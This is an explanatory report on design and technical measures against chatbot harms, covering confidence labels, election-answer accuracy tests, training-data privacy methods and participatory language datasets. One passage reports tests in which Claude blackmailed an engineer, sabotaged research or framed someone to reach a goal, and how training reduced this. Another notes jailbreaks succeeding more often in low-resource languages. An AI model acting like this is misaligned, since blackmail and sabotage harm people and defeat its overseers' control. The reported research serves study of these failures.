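A chatbot could also tell people how sure it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this on 5,151 people, each of whom studied a screenshot of one conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot answered a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong; the false medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of the usual 100 mg. One group saw the answer alone. Each of the other groups also saw one signal: a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or those icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

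The confidence indicators had tiny effects. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the indicators affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned them without regard to correctness. Ratings of accuracy and trust often did not differ from those of the group that saw no indicator.

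People disagree about what "85% confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, whose interpretations included the probability that the answer was right, the proportion of the answer that was right, and the proportion that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to.

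Participants in the experiment gave their impressions of a single screenshot and weren't asked to act on the answer, so the experiment can't rule out larger effects on behaviour. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." changed both trust and reliance, though the effect depended heavily on the wording. They also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Warnings are most useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers, which requires the system to estimate its own reliability well.

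### AI labels and human-like personas

A label saying that the speaker is an AI corrects the mistaken belief that a person wrote the answer, but it does much less for people who already know. Participants in Kim's experiment knew that Theta was an AI and still usually agreed with its wrong answers. One wrote, "I just trusted the AI when I didn't know the answer already".

Microsoft's standard disclaimer goes further and tells users that AI content may be incorrect and that they should check it. But because it appears under every answer, it can't help users decide which ones to check. Microsoft itself lists easy-to-miss disclaimers among the causes of overreliance.

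Designers also choose a persona, the character a product presents through its name, voice and manner. In human conversation, a fluent, assured reply is often a sign that the speaker knows the subject, and users may assume the same of a chatbot that seems human. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests toning down cues such as typing indicators and text that appears word by word, and opening with a statement of what the model is for and where it falls short. It claims only that these measures "may" help. The case for them is weaker than for source links because it rests more on reasoning about how people respond to human-like cues than on direct tests of overreliance.

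A chatbot's warm, attentive manner is harder to change than a typing indicator is to remove, because that manner may be why someone uses the product, particularly a companion app. Designers could instead vary the manner by subject, so that a chatbot that jokes about films answers a question about medication plainly and refers the user to a pharmacist.

### Steps that make people think first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Interface researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for such a step, which makes the user think before continuing. For example, a chatbot might ask for the user's own answer before showing the model's.

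*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI tool produced a plan and a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that combining such steps may be harmful. Participants nonetheless rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful, so a company choosing between the two by user ratings would probably pick the less effective one.

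Forcing steps can fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, describes a study in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced the bias the recommendations introduced. The failure was worst among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need such steps most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing steps increased undue deference to the machine, and also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

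*AI Watchdog* reports another result that helps explain this mixed record. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The same is probably true of an added verification step. A voter who sees a pop-up saying to verify a deadline has to find the right county website, and many will close the pop-up instead. If the pop-up shows the official page with the date on it, they can check at a glance.

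An extra step works best just before an action that is hard to undo, such as making a payment or submitting a form. A confirmation screen there can show exactly what the system is about to send and where it got the information. If the same screen appears before every trivial action, people will learn to click through it.

### Defaults and reports of bad answers

A default is a setting that applies unless someone changes it, so it reaches people who never open a link or a menu. Protective settings for minors work this way. For voting questions, the important default is web search, because election rules keep changing after a model's training text ends. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports testing two Claude models on more than 600 questions about the US midterms. With search available, the models used it 92% and 95% of the time. These figures don't show whether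 the answers were right.

Product teams can also change where sources appear by default. Kim and colleagues propose placing them above the explanation, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people engage more with source text they can open inside the answer than with links to other sites. Either change would reach some of the people who never click.

A button for reporting bad answers works later in the harm pathway, so it can't help the first person to receive a bad answer, but it can protect others if staff read the report and correct the problem. Microsoft advises teams to offer specific categories, such as output that wasn't factual or had no sources, and to tell users that a report includes their prompt and the response. Reporting is poorly suited to detecting overreliance, though, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. Few reports may therefore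 mean either that the answers are good or that people believe the bad ones.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

In autumn 2026 a nonprofit tested how often chatbots gave voters wrong information. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products. The research firm Dewey Digital took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters ask.

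In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were inaccurate or outdated. In a separate test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) judged 29% of answers to generic English prompts incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% potentially misleading. The tests used different questions and standards, so comparing them doesn't show whether chatbots improved.

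According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets other organisations' software send text straight to the model. The testers responded that the web version had given comparable results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

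Anthropic's reply describes a real difference between a model and a product. On Claude.ai, a question about registration or polling places brings up a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service. Anthropic's apps also give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message in each conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to these instructions do not apply to the developer interface. A newspaper that builds a voting guide on Claude therefore gets the model without the banner or the app's instructions, and has to supply its own. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces that ChatGPT now shows registration deadlines and voting locations compiled by the nonprofit Democracy Works. A company that uses an OpenAI model in its own product can't assume that it will get this ChatGPT feature.

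However, if the testers are right about the web version, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. A banner with a good link doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the text beneath it, and most people in Kim's experiment ignored the links.

The test also found that chatbots gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. A missing answer can't cause over-reliance, but a Spanish-speaking voter still needs to know the deadline. A refusal that displayed the official page in Spanish would be safer than a wrong answer and more useful than no answer.

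### When safer design costs usage

Companies that earn money from use or subscriptions have a conflict of interest, because design changes that reduce harm may also make a product less appealing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that forcing steps often reduce usability and satisfaction, and Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often found the most effective steps frustrating. Participants in Kim's experiment preferred answers with both links and an explanation to answers with links alone, although the answers with both misled them more easily. A less human-like persona may also give people less reason to come back. None of these studies measured how many customers a company would lose, and a product team whose bonus depends on daily users has a reason not to measure it.

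Designers can argue that overreliance is also bad for business. After Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right, trust among those who had seen a confidence indicator fell by 1.4 points out of five if the answer was wrong and rose by less than half a point if it was right. On average, trust also fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. After a confident answer proved false, one interviewee said, "I would probably not use AI again". Some protection also requires no measurable extra mental effort from users, as with the questions about assumptions in Ghosh's experiment.

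This reply is strongest where users find out about mistakes. Warren's participants found out because the researchers told them, and a voter turned away at a polling station will find out too. But someone who repeats a false fact for years may never lose trust in its source, and the company then loses nothing from the error. An internal rule can make up for some of the missing incentive. In Microsoft's design reviews, a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails automatically, whatever its other scores. But the company sets the standard and grades its own products, and the rule covers only how a product presents its answers. It doesn't address the accuracy of Copilot's answers about how to vote, one in four of which was wrong or out of date.

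## Technical research: data, training and filters

A better interface can help a reader check a wrong answer, but it doesn't help a stranger whose phone number the model has already shown. Researchers try to prevent such leaks by changing the training text, the training procedure or the software that handles the model's output. The leaks happen because a model can memorise passages from its training text and reproduce them almost word for word. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees, and it can do that for a particular phone number only by learning the digits.

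*Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm* (Kumar, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023) surveys the practical methods then available for detecting and reducing harms from language models, and the limitations of each. Most of the methods in the table below already existed in some form. The main change since then is the scale at which developers use them. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues thought that redaction and differentially private training might be impractical for text from across the internet. Google has since trained a small model on such text with differential privacy, and OpenAI's public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra mentions deduplication and filtering "to reduce personal information", but gives no figure for how much remains.

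| Measure | What goes in | What changes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Raw training text | Software masks names, numbers and addresses | Details the software misses; descriptions that identify someone without a name |
| Deduplication | Training text | Each passage occurs fewer times | Details that occur once, or in many different wordings |
| Private training | Training examples | No single example has much influence | Facts that many examples contain |
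| Post-training to decline | Sample requests and good replies | The model usually refuses to give out private details | Answers to requests unlike the samples |
| Output filter | The model's draft answer | Software blocks or masks some answers | Leaks that look harmless to the filter |
| Leakage test | Prompts and known training text | Nothing, until developers act on the results | Leaks that the prompts don't trigger |

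### Redacting the training text

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal information in text so that software can mask it. It labels eight kinds: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Older tools mostly look for fixed formats, so they can recognise a phone number but struggle with decisions that depend on context, such as whether a name belongs to a private person or a public figure.

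On a benchmark whose labelling errors OpenAI had corrected, Privacy Filter found 98.08% of the personal details (its recall), and 96.79% of what it masked was personal (its precision). At those rates, a dataset with a million personal details would keep about 19,000 of them and lose about 33,000 harmless items. The filter did much worse on a benchmark of specialised text, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54%. OpenAI raised the score to 96% by training the filter on a small amount of similar text. OpenAI also warns that performance may vary across languages, scripts and naming conventions, so people whose names were rare in the filter's training data may get less protection.

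Masking too much is also a problem. In OpenAI's sample email, the filter masks the sender's phone number and the date of a product launch, which is not personal information. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of redaction tools for companies, measures how many useful business terms survive as well as how many personal details the tools find. A planner should ask for both numbers, because a tool could achieve perfect recall by masking everything.

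Removing one person's details can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses. They gave it 25,000 prompts, deleted from the text every address it produced, and repeated the fine-tuning from the original model. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first had not. The same prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Retraining without deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the result.

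Removing personal data is still worthwhile. In another of their experiments, a model trained on the full set of addresses produced 283 of them, while one trained on half the set produced 57. But a company that deletes data only for people who ask can't assume everyone else is as safe as before.

### Removing duplicates

A model is more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times in its training data. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier research in which memorisation rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from ten copies to 100 added about as much as going from one to ten. It also reports that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, calls deduplication standard practice and cites a retraining experiment in which removing duplicates significantly reduced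 privacy risks. For the open model *K2-V2* (2025), removing exact duplicates eliminated about 17% of the documents and left 40 billion.

Exact copies are easier to remove from training data than near-copies. According to research cited in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), passages that differ slightly contribute to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text memorised less, but noted that no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes catches every duplicate. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning but different wording increasingly affect training as duplicates do. That paper is about model quality, not privacy, but the same may well apply to a home address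 that ten local newspapers each report in different words.

Deduplication also can't remove a secret that someone posted once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to remove bank passwords or medical records. Borkar's experiment supports this, since every email address in the training text occurred exactly once and the model still output some of them.

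### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any single example, including one that occurs only once. It is a property of the training procedure, and the definition compares what the procedure would produce with and without that example:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

- *M* is the training procedure, including its random choices, and *M(D)* is the model that results from training on the dataset *D*.
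- *D′* is the same dataset without one example. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, describe it as a counterfactual in which a person's secret is gone, so that anything released from it poses no risk to that person.
- *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would correctly complete the sentence "Maria Silva's phone number is".
- ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. A smaller ε gives more privacy.
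- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which developers usually set very close to zero.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every set *S*, and also with *D* and *D′* swapped. If ε is 1, the first term allows a factor of *e*, about 2.7. If a model trained without Maria's example has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing her number, a model trained with it can then have a chance of at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. If ε and δ were both zero, the two probabilities would have to be equal, so the model could learn nothing from anyone's data.

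The guarantee is relative, so it doesn't make every disclosure unlikely. Suppose other text already gives the model a 30% chance of working out where Maria lives. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, adding her example could raise that chance to about 74%. This limit comes from applying the inequality to the model's chance of failing, which can fall from 70% to no less than 70% divided by 2.7, or about 26%. Inferences about someone from other people's data don't violate differential privacy, because the model could make them without that person's example. Bai and colleagues explain that the ε values of separate releases from the same data can be summed, so a company that publishes two models, each with an ε of 1, provides a combined guarantee of 2, which permits a factor of about 7.4.

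### Private training and its cost

In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each example, which is a list of small changes to the model's numbers that would make that example more probable. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and updates the model. Private training adds two operations:

1. Clip each gradient. If its overall size is greater than a limit *C*, shrink it to *C*.
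2. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to *C*.

With *B* examples in a batch, *gᵢ* for the gradient of example *i*, and σ for the amount of noise, the update uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Clipping stops an unusual example, such as a page with a rare phone number, from changing the model much. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the training data. An accounting method tracks the privacy loss over all the updates and gives the final ε and δ.

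Google used this procedure for VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training text came from a collection of 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each example was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each update used about 518,000 sequences. Large batches help because the amount of noise stays the same as the batch grows, so it has less effect relative to the combined examples. The guarantee was an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion.

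To test for memorisation, the team took about a million samples from the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when they allowed for small differences, but detected some in every other Gemma model they tested.

The privacy protections greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. The protections didn't cause the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used the older design and training methods of Gemma 2. Still, in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

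The guarantee also protects sequences rather than people. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that appears in many training sequences. Someone's address may appear on dozens of web pages. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. In general, protecting *k* examples together multiplies ε by *k*, so the permitted factor for a sequence that occurs seven times rises from 7.4 to *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. This is a worst-case limit, not an estimate of actual leakage, but it shows why private training works better on text without duplicates.

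Private training can also increase another harm, hallucination. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about recent AI products, an automated checker found 37.7% of the model's claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so training at the stricter ε of 8 produced no measurable gain. The difference between ordinary training and an ε of 16 was not statistically significant on these articles, but human raters found the same pattern. Among the more accurate articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

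Ramesh and colleagues find that the noise added in private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. So the model makes false statements about rare facts instead of leaving them out. Testing how well a model predicts text, a common way to measure quality, did not reveal this problem, and the private models often scored better on that test. A hospital that uses private training to protect its patients should also check that the model summarizes their records accurately.

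An organisation can limit the procedure to fine-tuning a model on its own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes this as a way to protect that data from extraction. It suits a deployer with confidential records, because the deployer is responsible for those records. It does not protect people whose information appears in the original training text, and the *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

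### Training a model to decline

In post-training, developers can collect requests for a private person's details, write or select replies that decline, and train the model to give similar replies. The model's weights may still contain the person's phone number, but the model becomes much less likely to reveal it when someone asks.

Such training can fail in two ways. The model may answer a request it should refuse, or refuse one it should answer, such as a question about a senator's office number or a request to format a user's own address list. Developers can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so an improvement is most valuable when it reduces both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%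 and Sol refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12, and the rate for private information may be quite different.

A good refusal rate on one set of requests may not carry over to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with a different kind of misbehaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in this way in 22% of cases.

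The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations that resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the tests only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the replies in the training data also included ethical reasoning, and to about 1% when the researchers used nearly three times as much of this data. But training on conversations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

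A second dataset was much less like the test. Its users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them, so the AI itself had no opportunity to do anything wrong. Training on this dataset improved the test score just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best on the separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

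Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct behaviour, but they don't fully understand the effect. Their experiments mainly used two sizes of model at a single company, and none concerned private data. They also point out that no set of tests can rule out misbehaviour in situations it doesn't cover.

Even so, the results are a good reason to write more than "train the model" on a mitigation map. Two teams could both do that, get equally good scores and end up with very different models. Training on the test also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. For example, a team working on private data might train a model to refuse direct questions about where someone lives, then test it with more questions of the same kind. The model could score very well and still insert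 a memorised address into a letter that a user asked it to draft.

A better entry would name the training data and a test that differs from it. For example, it could read, "Train on varied requests involving private people, with replies that explain the decision; test on letter-writing and research tasks left out of training." The evidence column should then give the test result.

### Filters on the output

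An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. It may look for text in a known format, such as a card number, or use a classifier, a model that estimates how likely the text is to contain prohibited content. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system blocks the answer, masks part of it or sends it for review.

Like a redaction tool, a filter can miss leaks and raise false alarms, and the false alarms can greatly outnumber the leaks if leaks are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a stranger's private details, and a filter catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Out of a million answers, it would stop 98 leaks, miss two and block about 10,000 harmless answers. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more leaks through. The right setting depends on the product, since a wrongly blocked answer matters more to a doctor looking up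 a patient's record than to someone asking for a recipe.

Context is even harder for a filter to handle, because the same phone number could be a leak from the training text, a business's public line, or something the user typed a minute earlier. A filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish these cases, so it needs access to the conversation, which means more software handles private data. A filter also protects only the system it is part of. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Redaction and private training still have an effect, because they shaped the weights.

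### Testing for leaks

Developers need to test whether these measures worked, but a correct phone number in an answer doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in their training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 527 email addresses correctly, about 1% of those tested. On average, the prompt already contained about 90% of each of these addresses, usually because it included the person's name or organisation. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with few such hints, the success rate fell almost to zero in all 32 languages.

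Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated memorisation. This affects the choice of countermeasure, because deleting an address from the training text won't stop a model from guessing it from a name and a company's usual format. The distinction matters less to the person who receives unwanted email, since a correct guess reaches the same inbox. The result doesn't show that memorisation is negligible everywhere. Luo's models were trained on a very large body of web text, whereas Borkar's were fine-tuned on a much smaller dataset containing the addresses, which probably made the addresses easier to extract.

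Planting invented strings in the training text avoids the problem of lucky guesses. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a test that plants such strings at different frequencies, up to 50 times the lowest, and compares ordinary with private fine-tuning. Developers can also try to predict which passages a model will memorise before they fine-tune it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), a classifier that took account of duplicates ranked passages the model would memorise above those it wouldn't between 93% and 99.9% of the time. A team could then remove or reword the passages at greatest risk.

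A model that passes a test for leaking personal data can still leak it after further training. Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that a model did not produce right after training on them but did produce after further training on other text. When they removed later passages containing similar names and repeated the training, the model produced only ten of the 177. They recommend that audits cover the data from every stage of a model's training. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't do this, because it has never seen the original training text.

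## Participatory dataset projects

Like redaction tools, other safeguards can work less well in some languages than in others. A model that declines a harmful request in English may grant it in Yoruba. Weidinger and colleagues list lower performance for some social groups among their 21 risks, and speakers of under-represented languages are one such group. Participatory dataset projects try to reduce this harm by giving those speakers a say in the data.

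### The gap in 2026

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models respond to harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages, and to the same requests in English. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the ten models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
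|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best commercial model is nearly as safe in these languages as in English, though it writes less well in them. The safety gap is much wider for the models in the last three rows, which anyone can download and run. The grader comes from the same company as the top-scoring model and may favour it, although the researchers had people check a sample of the grader's judgements.

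Some of the apparent safety is accidental. Azime and colleagues often found "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its reply is garbled or incomplete. A model that replies in broken Twi to a request for a phishing email doesn't help the fraudster, but it would also fail a nurse asking about a drug. Counting unhelpful replies as refusals therefore makes a model look safer than it is. If the model's Twi improved without any safety training in Twi, it could start writing usable phishing emails.

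*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that attempts to bypass a model's safety training succeed more than seven times as often in languages with little data as in languages with plenty of it. Anyone with a translation tool can exploit this weakness, so it also puts people who don't speak those languages at risk.

A shortage of text is a large part of the cause. Oromo has about 37 million speakers, but one large web collection that Azime and colleagues consulted holds only 88 megabytes of Oromo text. It holds five megabytes of Wolof, which has about five million speakers. More scraping won't help much if the text isn't online, so someone has to write, record or label it.

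### Masakhane and MasakhaNER

Masakhane is an online community of researchers who work on African languages. According to *Masakhane* (2020), it began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers, and first worked on machine translation. At the five main language-processing conferences that year, authors listed 2,695 affiliations, and five were African institutions.

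That count comes from *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), which describes one of the community's best-known datasets. It is for named-entity recognition, the task of finding dates and the names of people, places and organisations in text. A redaction tool has to do much the same thing. The dataset's first version covers ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba.

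Any dataset project has to decide who sets the aim, who gathers and labels the data, how to handle disagreements between labellers, what contributors get in return, who may reuse the result and who maintains it. For MasakhaNER, community members, language speakers and outside researchers set the aim together. They took sentences from local news outlets so that the data would contain names that local readers encounter. Between two and six native speakers labelled the data for each language, and they met in workshops to discuss disagreements and correct mistakes. They were unpaid, but all of them are among the paper's 61 authors. The team released the data and code publicly, and a follow-up, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022), expanded the dataset, which now covers 20 languages according to the survey *HausaNLP* (2025).

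The researchers trained XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, on about 14,000 labelled English sentences and tested it on six of the African languages, where its average F1 score was 37. Training it instead on the community's sentences in each language, at most about 2,200 per language, raised the average to 77. Training on Hausa and testing on the other languages gave 53, so even data from a different African language was more useful than a much larger amount of English.

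Participants controlled nearly every decision, largely because they were often the researchers themselves. That makes the arrangement hard to copy, since authorship matters much more to a student who wants a research career than to a market trader who speaks excellent Luo. The task was also easy to agree on. After discussion, most people can accept that "Kano" is a place, whereas two speakers may never agree on whether a joke is hateful.

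### Aya

Aya was a much larger project, run by Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI. It collected examples for post-training, each consisting of a request and a good reply. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and that the finished dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Contributors could write new examples, edit existing ones or rate other people's. They earned points on a public leaderboard but no pay. The organisers tried to post gifts to committed volunteers, but sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

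Contributors had considerable control over the content. Telugu speakers added examples of Sathakam, a genre of poetry taught in their schools, and others argued with the organisers about which dialects counted as separate languages. The organisers had planned around the 101 languages that an existing model, mT5, supported. Wolof wasn't one of them, but its speakers contributed so much that it went into the dataset anyway. However, *Aya Model* (2024), the companion paper on the resulting model, states that Wolof "had to be excluded from training", presumably because mT5 had never learned it. The choice of mT5 as the base model had already limited what the volunteers' data could change.

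Participation was also uneven. A small number of people wrote most of the examples, so the opinions and interests of one or two contributors may dominate the data in some languages. Singh and colleagues warn that the French data might contain much more about France than about Senegal or Québec. The Burmese group began with 35 volunteers and stopped when civil war broke out.

In a model trained on all the project's data, the effect of the volunteers' hand-written examples would be hard to tell apart from that of the other 513 million examples the project released, nearly all of them adapted or machine-translated from existing datasets. Tiny Aya Global, a later Cohere model, scores higher than Llama 3.1 8B in African languages in the table above, but its safety score in those languages is still about 30 points below its score in English.

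### Data that teaches a language and data that defines harm

MasakhaNER and Aya mainly improve models' abilities. Aya's platform had no specific flag for toxic text, and its contributors weren't trying to define what a chatbot should refuse. Safety data has to define this, and the people who write it need to know which requests are dangerous in a particular place.

AfriGuard is a recent project whose two lead authors belong to Masakhane. The researchers drew up ten categories of harm from existing lists and the work of two experts on AI governance in Africa, whom they also met. They then used the language model Grok 3 to create scenarios for each country and write two harmful and two harmless requests for each scenario. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as the UN refugee agency in Goma, Democratic Republic of Congo. One harmful request is for a phishing email seeking donations, and one harmless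 request is about how to register a charity there. Software translated the requests, and paid native speakers corrected the translations and labelled each request as safe or unsafe.

A machine generated nearly all of the material, but native speakers could correct it and decide its labels. Azime and colleagues chose this method partly so that people would not have to write disturbing text. The method's weakness is that reviewers can reject a bad scenario more easily than notice a missing one. Reviewers found about 85% of the scenarios plausible for Wolof, the only language in the set from a mainly French-speaking setting, compared with about 99% or more for every other language.

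Training on the data made Tiny Aya Earth, another Cohere model, better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. Its F1 score on this task rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, and proper refusals replaced many of its garbled replies. A second model got much better at spotting unsafe requests in English but worse at naming the type of harm. Because the training examples also included a larger, machine-made set that no human had labelled, the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the native speakers' work.

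Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, gave contributors a bigger role. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) follows its work on Hindi prompts for a safety test run by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Tattle invited 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, who had experienced online abuse or worked with its victims. They wrote prompts together in six 90-minute workshops. Tattle picked the first hazard, hate, from MLCommons' list of 12. The group chose the second, "sex-related crimes", then argued that the category should be about sexual violence instead. In an earlier Tattle project, a list of slurs, contributors pointed out that some words for women also demean sex work as a job, so "profession" became a new label. Translating an English test into Hindi would probably not have produced either change.

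Labellers may still disagree about what is harmful after discussing a written definition. AfriGuard decides each category of harm by majority vote. Suppose seven of ten labellers find a word harmless, and the three who object are the only ones it targets. A majority vote would record the word as harmless, and the data would not show the objection. A dataset can instead keep every label, along with some information about who gave it. Developers would still have to decide whose judgement to follow, but they could see that they were making a choice. Tattle's slur list does this only in part, by recording how severe each word is and whether people also use it casually.

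A mitigation map should list test prompts and training examples separately, even when the same people wrote both, because testing alone changes nothing.

### Unpaid work and limited power

Critics object that these projects get valuable work for nothing. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites a *Time* investigation that found Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour for classifying disturbing text for ChatGPT. Aya's contributors were unpaid, but they chose the work and, according to Singh and colleagues, were motivated by community, identity and social justice. This partly answers the objection, but a project that relies on such motives will attract mostly people who can afford to work for free. One of Tattle's contributors, an assistant professor, described the payment as "like a gift or a prize" and acknowledged that others might not see it that way.

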